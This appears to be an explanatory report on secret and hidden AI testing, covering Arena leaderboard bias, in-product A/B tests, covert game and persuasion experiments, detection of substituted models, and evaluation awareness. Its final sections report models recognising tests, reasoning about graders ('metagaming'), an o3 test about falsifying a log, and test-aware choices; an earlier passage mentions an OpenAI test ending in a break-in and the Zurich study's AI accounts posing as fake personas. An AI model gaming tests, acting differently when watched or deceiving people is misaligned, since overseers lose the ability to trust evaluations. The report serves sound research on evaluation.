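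Some models also appear more often than others. On 31 January 2025, a private Google variant called "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles the researchers collected (34%), while no model from the non-profit Allen AI appeared in more than 3.5% on any day they counted. The daily samples were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, and said it does so to improve users' experience.

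This data could help a company train for the test because people often ask the same things. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data did not make the model better in general.

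The experiment shows that a model can become much better at Arena's kind of question without improving elsewhere. But Arena pointed out that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, while people vote on Arena itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many points a company would gain on the real leaderboard.

### Arena's defence

Arena's first defence was that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, so anyone could know that companies tested models anonymously. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies may test multiple variants. In Scheppele's terms, the anonymous tests were a shallow secret, while the number of variants behind a score was a deeper one. Arena added that it lets any company enter as many variants as its system can handle, and that larger companies enter more because they develop more.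 This answers the charge of favouritism only if smaller developers knew they could ask to enter several variants.

Arena also argued that the effect of luck disappears as people vote on the released model. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 points in the table. A score based only on votes cast after release is free of this bias, because the winning version was not chosen based on those votes. But Arena's policy does not say that it discards the earlier votes. If it counts both, the error shrinks only in proportion to the earlier votes' share of the total. For example, if a company tests 27 identical copies with 2,000 votes each, the winner starts about 16 points too high and is still about 8 points too high after another 2,000 votes.

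The remaining argument was that Arena helps companies find their best models, which benefits users too. This fairly defends the real improvement, as long as voters prefer answers that are actually better. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, doubts that they always do, noting that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to win. He was also disappointed by Arena's initial response, that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. A company can still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. According to The Decoder, Arena disputed that testing several variants automatically gives an advantage, but the derivation shows that it does on average, at least until enough people have voted on the released model.

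### The Llama 4 case

The most public dispute about a private test was over a different problem, because the ranked version of the model was not the one users could get. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena, which puzzled users because they did not find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, explains that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

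In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry, named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version customised to please human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 battle results for people to inspect, added the public version of Maverick to the site and promised to update its rules.

More votes could not have corrected this error, because they would only have made the score more precise for an experimental version that users could not get. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* leaves out Meta's name and describes a provider that tested 27 private variants "before making one model public at the second position". This wording combines the two problems and obscures that the model in second place was not the one Meta released.

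### What Arena changed

By mid-2025, LMArena had put in writing, in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, that every company could test several versions before release and withdraw them. It also promised to publish a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models hardly appeared in battles any more, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired.

Arena said in its reply to the study that it planned to mark a score as provisional until a released model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The rule that LMArena (2025) adopted in September covers every model that a company tests anonymously and then releases, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes. The "preliminary" label appeared on the site on 18 September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

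By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also included rules to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case. A company that offers a model openly on Arena may now have its score published up to two weeks before the official release. The company must confirm in writing that this is the model it intends to release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs. A company that tests models anonymously and publishes no early score does not have to give this confirmation.

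Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, still lets companies test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during the test. Companies cannot stop the test of a public model this way. Arena now usually gives public models an equal chance of appearing in a battle, with some adjustments, whereas in 2025 models with higher scores were more likely to appear. The changelog up to 26 October 2026 records no limit on the number of private variants and no publication of their scores.

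These changes may not have removed the bias. Arena could check by comparing each model's preliminary score with a score based only on votes cast after the model's release. If luck still inflates the preliminary scores, they will be higher on average than the later ones. Neither the policy nor the changelog includes such a comparison.

### Three remedies

Singh and colleagues' most urgent recommendation is that Arena publish the scores of all variants and forbid companies to retract them. Willison asked for a similar disclosure in a footnote to the top model's score, giving the number of versions its maker tested and how they did. Readers could then estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck and see whether the company had one unusual success or a generally strong group of models. Companies could still test in secret if Arena waited until after the launch to publish the scores. Some might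 test less if they knew their failures would become public. Some sponsors of drug trials similarly prefer to leave bad results unpublished.

A limit on the number of variants is easier to introduce but less effective. The researchers suggest, for example, a maximum of three at a time for each company. With *s* = 10, this reduces the gain from luck from 20 points to 8.5 if the company runs only one round. But a company could test 27 variants in nine rounds. The researchers' more detailed proposal prevents this by limiting the total for each launch, which would also reduce the data that a single company can collect.

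Arena could remove the luck entirely by scoring the released model afresh and ignoring all earlier votes. It did something similar in July 2026, when it updated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards to include only votes from 1 July onwards. If Arena did this for every released model and tested the version that users receive, it would also prevent another Llama 4 case. Companies could no longer announce a rank on launch day, because Arena needs at least 1,000 votes for a stable score. Readers would still not know how many versions a company had tried, so fresh scoring works best if all the results are published too.

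## Testing capabilities on people who use an ordinary product

Visitors to Arena and OpenRouter know they are trying an unnamed model. A company with its own chatbot or coding assistant can also measure a new model on people who think they are using the usual one. This works if ordinary use of the product supplies both the task and some evidence of success. For example, programmers bring their own problems to a coding assistant, and the company can see whether they keep the code the assistant writes. Ordinary use doesn't supply the tasks or the evidence needed to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

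### How an in-product test works

Software companies routinely compare two versions of a product on their users, a method called A/B testing. To test a model this way, the company divides its users into groups at random. A program can do this by hashing each account number together with the experiment's name and converting the result into a number from 0 to 99. Accounts numbered 0, about 1% of the total, receive the new model, and accounts numbered 1 serve as the comparison group. An account gets the same number every time, so its owner stays with one model throughout the test. The company can switch users to the new model without changing the name they see on the screen.

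The company then logs what users do, such as whether they rate an answer highly, ask the same question again, keep the suggested code or come back the next day, and compares the averages of the two groups. Because the company assigned the models at random, a large difference probably comes from the new model, though it may reflect speed rather than ability.

Records of ordinary product use are only indirect evidence of a model's ability. Some users accept a wrong answer, and others abandon a correct one because it is too long. The records also tend to understate what the model could do, because few users write the careful prompts that testers use to draw out its abilities, and the safeguards stay on.

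In February 2023, Microsoft put an unannounced model into Bing, a widely used product. It described the model behind the new Bing chatbot as a "next-generation" OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, but did not name it. Five weeks later, when OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running an early version of it. GeekWire noted that many people had already assumed this. Microsoft presented Bing as a new product, not as a capability test, but real use exposed faults in the model. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot sometimes insisted that false information was correct or tried to persuade users to leave their spouses.

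### How many users a test needs

Suppose users complete 50% of their tasks with the old model and the company wants to detect a rise to 51%. Each user's result is a success or a failure, so the variance is *σ*² = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With *n* users in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2*σ*²/*n*).

Testers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To achieve both, the true difference *δ* must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first requirement plus 0.84 for the second). Solving *δ* = 2.8 × √(2*σ*²/*n*) for *n* gives

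*n* ≈ 16 *σ*² / *δ*² = 16 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 40,000 users per group.

A chatbot with 100 million users could run this test on 0.08% of them, counting both groups. Detecting a larger improvement takes far fewer people, about 1,600 per group for a rise to 55% and 400 per group for a rise to 60%.

Studying rare tasks requires more users. If only one user in a thousand brings a problem the company wants to study, it needs 40 million users per group to find 40,000 relevant ones. Repeated requests from the same person add less information than requests from different people, because someone who struggles with one task often struggles with the next. A company with many users can therefore easily measure small changes in common abilities, but many of the abilities that worry governments rarely come up in ordinary use.

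### Which abilities ordinary use can reveal

The table gives a rough judgement for seven kinds of ability.

| Ability | What ordinary use supplies | What is missing | Can a company hide the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing users | Ratings and choices | Little | Yes |
| Playing games | Opponents of known strength | Little | Yes, until opponents notice |
| Coding | Real problems, and code that users keep or discard | Known answers | Mostly |
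| Persuasion | Conversations about people's opinions | A measure of changed opinions and a fair human comparison | Partly |
| Long autonomous work | Projects that take hours or days | Identical tasks and a careful check of the finished work | Partly |
| Cyber attack | Some requests from security staff | A model without safeguards, and targets the tester may attack | Hardly at all |
| Help with biological weapons | General questions about biology | A model without safeguards, a comparison group and dangerous material | No |

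A product test of a model's coding can be useful, but it isn't a full capability evaluation, because it shows only how the model performs with the tools customers have. In OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, from January 2025, the model's task was to repair real software, and hidden tests checked each repair. It solved 61% of the tasks with OpenAI's internal tools and 39% with a simpler public set-up, although the two versions of the model also differed slightly. A company running a product test also has no hidden tests for a customer's program, so it may count a repair as successful because the customer kept it.

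This problem gets worse as tasks get longer. OpenAI gave o3-mini tasks such as setting up a server that runs a particular AI model. The automatic grader sometimes passed the result, but people who inspected the work found that o3-mini had left major parts unfinished or used an easier model instead. A company that logged only whether its agent reported success would miss such failures. It could ask customers to check the work, but they would then know that someone was evaluating it.

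Safeguards make it hard to test dangerous abilities in an ordinary product. Ten experts in radiological and nuclear weapons held 123 conversations with a version of o3-mini that had not been trained to refuse. They initially rated eight conversations as high risk, although reviewers later lowered all eight ratings. When OpenAI gave the same prompts to the version with safeguards, the model mostly refused. A test in the product would therefore have measured mostly refusals. Removing the safeguards for randomly chosen customers would expose the public to the danger that the test is supposed to assess.

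A model can score poorly even when safeguards don't make it refuse. OpenAI also asked o3-mini to find errors in 108 descriptions of laboratory procedures, and the version without safeguards scored 18%, while the version with them scored 23%. OpenAI could interpret these scores only because it knew the correct answers and had recruited 19 scientists with doctorates, whose median score was 42%. To measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people can do without it, testers must also compare people who use the model with people who attempt the same task without it. They must recruit both groups and supervise any laboratory work, so the participants will know that they are in a study.

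Cyber attacks are also hard to test this way because they need a target. A company can see whether a customer's security team finds its model useful, but it can't let the model attack an unsuspecting business as a test. OpenAI's internal test in July 2026 was supposed to stay in a closed environment, but it ended with a break-in at Hugging Face.

### Hidden players in online games

Games are unusually easy to use for hidden tests because the rules determine who won and many sites rank their human players. At the end of 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI company, tested a new version of its Go program, AlphaGo, on two Go servers under the names Magister and Master. Its opponents included Ke Jie, then the world's top player. *Secret identity of Go 'master' revealed* (Guo, 2017) gives AlphaGo's record as 60 straight wins. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* mentions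 reports that one game counted as a tie because the opponent's connection failed.

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said afterwards that the games were meant to check that the prototype was "working as well as we hoped", GeekWire reported. If the 60 results were independent, they give 95% confidence that the program would win at least 95% of such games. They don't show how much stronger it was than the professionals, because it never lost. The games were also fast, and Rémi Coulom, a developer of Go programs, said fast games favour computers.

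Master's opponents had not agreed to help test a program, though many players suspected that Master was one. It played about ten games a day with little rest, and the professional Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to any human who could beat it. Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, revealed its identity before the last game, which was against Gu.

In 2019, DeepMind sought players' consent before testing AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. According to *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, Blizzard, the game's publisher, let European players choose whether they might face the program. It did not reveal which matches AlphaStar was playing, because DeepMind wanted opponents to use their normal mix of strategies. A loss to AlphaStar lowered a player's rating like any other loss, and the program did not learn from the games. Vice reported that most players opted in.

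The existing ranking let DeepMind compare AlphaStar with human players. The Register (2019) reports that a version trained only on human games ranked in the top 16% of players, a middle version in the top 0.5%, and the final version in the top 0.15%. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents, or 68%. With 90 games, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. But each opponent's rating reflects many earlier games, so DeepMind needed far fewer matches than a company that has to compare two groups of ordinary users.

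The test stayed secret for about 50 games. Players then noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and in the recordings they saw actions a human could hardly perform. After that, DeepMind switched accounts regularly.

Meta ran a hidden test of its program Cicero in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate alliances and may break them. Meta's 2022 paper in *Science* reports that Cicero played 40 anonymous games against 82 people in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice that of its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. One player said in a chat after a game that they suspected Cicero was a bot, but the others did not act on the suspicion. The games tested negotiation as well as strategy. The players expected rivals to bargain and deceive, whereas people who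 discuss their real opinions online do not usually expect this of each other.

### Two persuasion tests on the same forum

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a commenter changes the author's mind, the author awards them a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich used deltas to measure how well AI could persuade people who did not know about the test.

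The draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how researchers randomly assigned new posts to three kinds of AI reply from November 2024 to March 2025. One used only the post. Another also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which a model guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies for each post, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a delay, usually about 15 minutes, to make it look natural.

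The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and analysed 478 after excluding those that had since disappeared. The replies earned deltas at these rates:

| Reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---:|
| Human comments | 2.7% |
| AI, using only the post | 16.8% |
| AI, using the author's personal details | 18.0% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% |

Personal details made little difference, since the margins of error for the first two kinds of AI reply overlap almost completely. Losing more than half the posts could have distorted the rates, but probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if no author of a missing post had awarded a delta, the AI rate would still be between 6% and 7%, assuming the groups were about equal in size.

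The comparison with humans has other weaknesses. People chose which posts to answer and may have written many comments quickly, while the AI system chose the best of 16 drafts. According to a complaint by the forum's moderators, included in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The system could invent personal experiences, which may persuade people in ways an honest commenter can't match, so the test didn't measure the model's skill in argument alone.

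The draft reports that no forum user said they suspected AI had written the comments. But Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the accounts that posted them, as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. He also said that neither Reddit nor the moderators had known about the study beforehand, according to 404 Media.

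OpenAI tested persuasion with posts from the same forum but did not run the test on the forum's users. When testing o3-mini, it collected existing posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models write replies to the posts. Human evaluators then read a post with one reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 such ratings, OpenAI calculated that a random reply from GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini would be rated more persuasive than a random human reply about 80% to 90% of the time.

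This figure can't be compared directly with Zurich's. OpenAI used persuasive human replies as its baseline, whereas the Zurich researchers counted all direct human replies to posts, including weak ones. OpenAI's evaluators also judged arguments about someone else's opinion, so their ratings do not show whether the post's author would have changed their mind. The Zurich experiment measured that, as well as whether the AI could pass as human in a real forum. OpenAI's method measured neither, but it avoided deceiving anyone on the forum.

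### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

One test came closer to what a chatbot company could do inside its own product. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

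Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A simple comparison needs about 14,000 people per group to detect the smaller effect reliably and about 120 to detect the larger one, by the formula above. Kalla's experiment is therefore good evidence that the covert effect was small, but it does not establish the exact size.

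The result also shows why a hidden test can understate an ability. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, whereas the open conversation was devoted to it. A company that ran only the covert version might underrate its model's ability to persuade because the model had few opportunities to do so. But the covert figure may be more relevant if the company wants to know how much its chatbot influences people in everyday use.

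Researchers who want to compare a model with the best humans must organise a contest that the participants know about. For *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited professional canvassers and champion debaters, offered them bonuses of £1,000 and let them prepare. Across 18,978 conversations, the AI systems were consistently more persuasive. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. A test run on an ordinary product would have no such experts, and they could hardly compete without knowing about it.

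Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Kalla's experiment supports this for conversations in which users don't seek a debate. It is weaker evidence about campaigns like the one in the Zurich study, where people had asked for counterarguments and did not suspect that a machine was writing them.

### How outsiders can detect a hidden model

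An outsider can send the same questions to a product many times and look for answers that seem to come from another model. Suppose the company chooses a model afresh for every request and sends a share *p* of requests to the hidden one. A single request misses the hidden model with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* requests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of reaching it at least once is therefore

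1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance is about 95%. The outsider must still recognise the unusual answer among 300 answers that already vary, because models generate text partly at random.

The calculation fails if the company assigns whole accounts to a model, as in the hashing method above. All 300 questions from one account then go to the same model, so the chance of reaching the hidden model stays at 1%. The outsider would need about 300 separate accounts. Even that many may not be enough if the company tests only certain users, for example paying customers in one country or accounts older than a month.

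Researchers at Princeton University have shown how to audit a chatbot through many real accounts, though they weren't looking for a hidden model. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how 160 ChatGPT users installed a browser extension that sent political questions from their accounts just before the US midterm elections. If a company were testing a hidden model on 1% of users, a sample this size would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of them. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Memory slightly changed the political slant of the answers, so two users can get different answers from the same model. Most audits miss such effects because they query the model through an API, the interface that other programs use, which can behave differently from the product.

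The researchers repeated the audit with 167 users a week after the election. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information. Afterwards none did, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). ChatGPT also named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576. The answers might have changed because OpenAI changed the model or the sources it searches, because the election was over, or because the researchers had put their questions into the past tense. An audit like this can show that a product's answers changed without showing why.

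### Comparing whole sets of answers

Statistical tests can find differences that no single answer reveals. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect many answers to the same prompts from a reference model, *P*, and from the service under suspicion, *Q*. They then measure the similarity *k* of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. From these similarities they estimate the distance between the two sources:

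*D*(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*P*, *P*′)] + E[*k*(*Q*, *Q*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*P*, *Q*)].

The first two terms are the average similarity of two answers from the same source, and the last uses answers from different sources. If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and *D* is zero. To check whether a positive estimate could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating the estimate each time.

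In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median probability of 77.4% of detecting changes such as compression or extra training of the model. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of the published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. The tester can also compare a service's answers with its earlier ones, so the method can be used to look for unannounced changes in a product whose weights are secret.

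This method mostly misses a small hidden test if the company assigns each request separately. If a share *p* of the answers comes from a hidden model *R*, the average features of all the answers move only a fraction *p* of the way towards those of *R*. Since *D* is a squared distance, it falls to *p*² × *D*(*P*, *R*). With *p* = 1%, the signal is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if every answer came from *R*.

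Fixed assignment makes this part easier, because all answers from an account then come from one model. A tester with 300 accounts can compare each account with the rest, which takes about 75,000 answers if each account supplies 250. The tester also needs a significance threshold stricter than 5%, because 300 comparisons at that level would produce about 15 false alarms even if there were no hidden model.

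Later methods deal with some of these weaknesses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that is better at detecting a substitute model when it handles only some of the requests. It also addresses the risk that a dishonest provider recognises strange test questions and sends them to the genuine model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes substitution from harmless changes in settings. A new setting usually makes all the answers slightly more or less typical of the model, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that are very unusual for that model.

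*KBF* (2026) compares what models know and don't know. Across 16 services, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved the provider money and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. But it needs an official version for comparison, so it works best against resellers who pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. A developer that tests a new model in its own product also controls the official version. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three such resellers and warns that a service that passes has only matched the reference on the questions asked.

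These methods detect that a model or its settings differ, but a company may have many reasons for the difference, such as a routine update or a cheaper way to run the model. Outsiders usually need the company's internal records or an admission to learn that it was running a capability test.

### The dispute over consent

Users rarely agree to a particular experiment. Companies rely instead on general terms of service, which few people read. The best-known dispute over this kind of consent began in June 2014, when Facebook published a study of emotions with researchers from Cornell University. For one week in 2012, the company had hidden some positive or negative posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether the users' own posts would change. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

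Facebook treated acceptance of its data policy as consent. *PNAS*, which published the study, later expressed concern that the company might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. As a private company, Facebook was not bound by the rules that US universities follow in such research. Critics objected that it had tried to influence people's moods without telling them. The average effect was small, but that doesn't fully resolve the objection, because some users may have been more vulnerable than others.

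The legal scholar Michelle Meyer defended such experiments in 2015. She argued that because a company may give a new version to everyone without asking, it is odd to object when the company gives it to half of them and checks whether it works. She called this inconsistency the "A/B illusion". In experiments that she and colleagues published in 2019, many people disapproved of a random comparison between two policies even when they did not object to either policy on its own.

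This is a good defence of an ordinary test of a new model. If the company could responsibly release the model to everyone, a trial on 1% of users exposes fewer people to its faults and makes those faults easier to find. It doesn't cover a treatment that the company couldn't openly give to everyone, such as a chatbot that secretly argues against its users' political views. It also doesn't justify the Zurich study, because the forum banned undisclosed AI comments and the researchers had no right to post them.

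The Zurich researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher but called the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the results. The researchers later decided not to publish, according to a university statement quoted by Engadget. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell feared that it had damaged the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people.

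The researchers could have asked the moderators for permission, and the moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. The researchers could also have invited members to join a study in which some replies would come from AI, without labeling each one, since labels might have changed how people behaved. AlphaStar's opponents had made a similar agreement, knowing they might face the program but not when.

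A chatbot company could offer the same choice by asking users once whether it may include them in unannounced model tests. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the results may not hold for all users. The comparison between the two models would still be fair, because the company would assign volunteers to them at random. Such general permission would be too vague for a test that tries to change people's opinions. The company would at least have to tell volunteers that the chatbot might try to persuade them, which could make them wary and weaken the effect under study.

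## Keeping a test hidden from the model that takes it

AlphaStar's opponents might have played differently if they had known which matches were part of the test. A language model can also behave differently when it recognises a test, and its score then no longer predicts how it will behave once deployed. Testers may therefore have to make a test look like ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways it can distort a result. In a capability evaluation, a model that recognizes the test may deliberately do badly or use that knowledge to cheat. In a test of conduct, it may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it believes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

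Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of test cases as tests and mistakes a share *b* of real conversations for tests. Its success rate is *r*₁ when it believes it is in a test and *r*₀ when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise the same, its test score is *a* *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) *r*₀ and its success rate in service is *b* *r*₁ + (1 − *b*) *r*₀. Subtracting the second from the first gives

error = (*a* − *b*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

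The error disappears if the model can't tell tests from real use (*a* = *b*) or if its belief doesn't affect its behavior (*r*₁ = *r*₀). Testers know much more about the first factor than the second.

### Two ways to measure recognition

Testers can show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine frontier models. They reported the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model reached 0.83, while the human judges reached 0.92. On transcripts of agents at work, the highest model score was 0.95.

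The question itself may make a model suspicious. AUROC partly corrects for this because it depends only on the order of the ratings, which stays the same if the question raises them all equally. It doesn't help if the question raises the ratings of some transcripts more than others.

Li and colleagues found two further problems with the method. First, Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, which they had chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1. Questions that suit one model can lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. Second, the source of the "real" transcripts affects the results. In one experiment, all six models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more genuine than conversations with other models. When Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each of 12 models, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company's family of closed models,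 the newest scored highest.

The other method is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and count them. A second model usually does the counting, following instructions like those in *Value Leakage* (2026). Under those instructions, even a hedged remark such as "this might be a test" counts, but a confident one scores higher. Mentions of a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario" also count.

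In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They used public and private tests, including alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

| Measure | Tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoned about grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
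| Wrote that it was in an alignment test | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

In one group of tests, the model reasoned about grading or oversight in only 0.84% of cases, although it could identify nearly all of them as tests when asked. Counting such remarks therefore gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test. Li and colleagues treat its answers to the direct question as an upper limit, assuming the model answers honestly. With the figures in the first row, *a* − *b* is about 0.94, so almost any effect of the model's belief on its behaviour would show up as an error in the score.

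Researchers who can read a model's internal activity can check whether it differs between tests and deployment, without questioning the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Outsiders can't use this method on closed models because they don't have access to the internal activity.

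### How recognition grew during training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, reported that such remarks became more common during an experimental run that was part of o3's training, before any safety training. At the start of the run, the model wrote that it was in an alignment test in 2% of samples from such tests. By the end, it did so in 20.6%.

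The run contained no alignment tests, so the model had not simply practised on them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a follow-up post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya published by OpenAI, offers a broader explanation. Developers reward a model in training when a grader approves its work, so reasoning about the grader, which the post calls "metagaming", can earn reward in many kinds of task. The post shows that metagaming increased in capability tests as well. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one of the tests metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

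A drop in such remarks also doesn't necessarily show that the model has changed its thinking. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% at a late stage of this training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

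### The readings of 2026

Most of the 2026 system cards and safety reports describe models recognising tests more than before. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, records fewer remarks about testing than for Opus 4.5, but adds that the model can often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. In June, Anthropic reported significantly more remarks about testing from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. It called the rates of recognition for Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized". OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also shows much more evaluation awareness than its predecessors, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which gives evidence both for and against an effect on the results. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*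 (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognise tests too.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 has the most detailed figure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card hardly estimates whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that estimate, *r*₁ − *r*₀, to correct the test results.

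Companies also use different measures, which can rank the same models differently. The UK's AISI found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). But when asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying the tests.

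### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). These results point in the opposite direction from the common fear that models behave better when they notice a test.

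The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because it took the warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison with real use, because the situations in that comparison matched only roughly.

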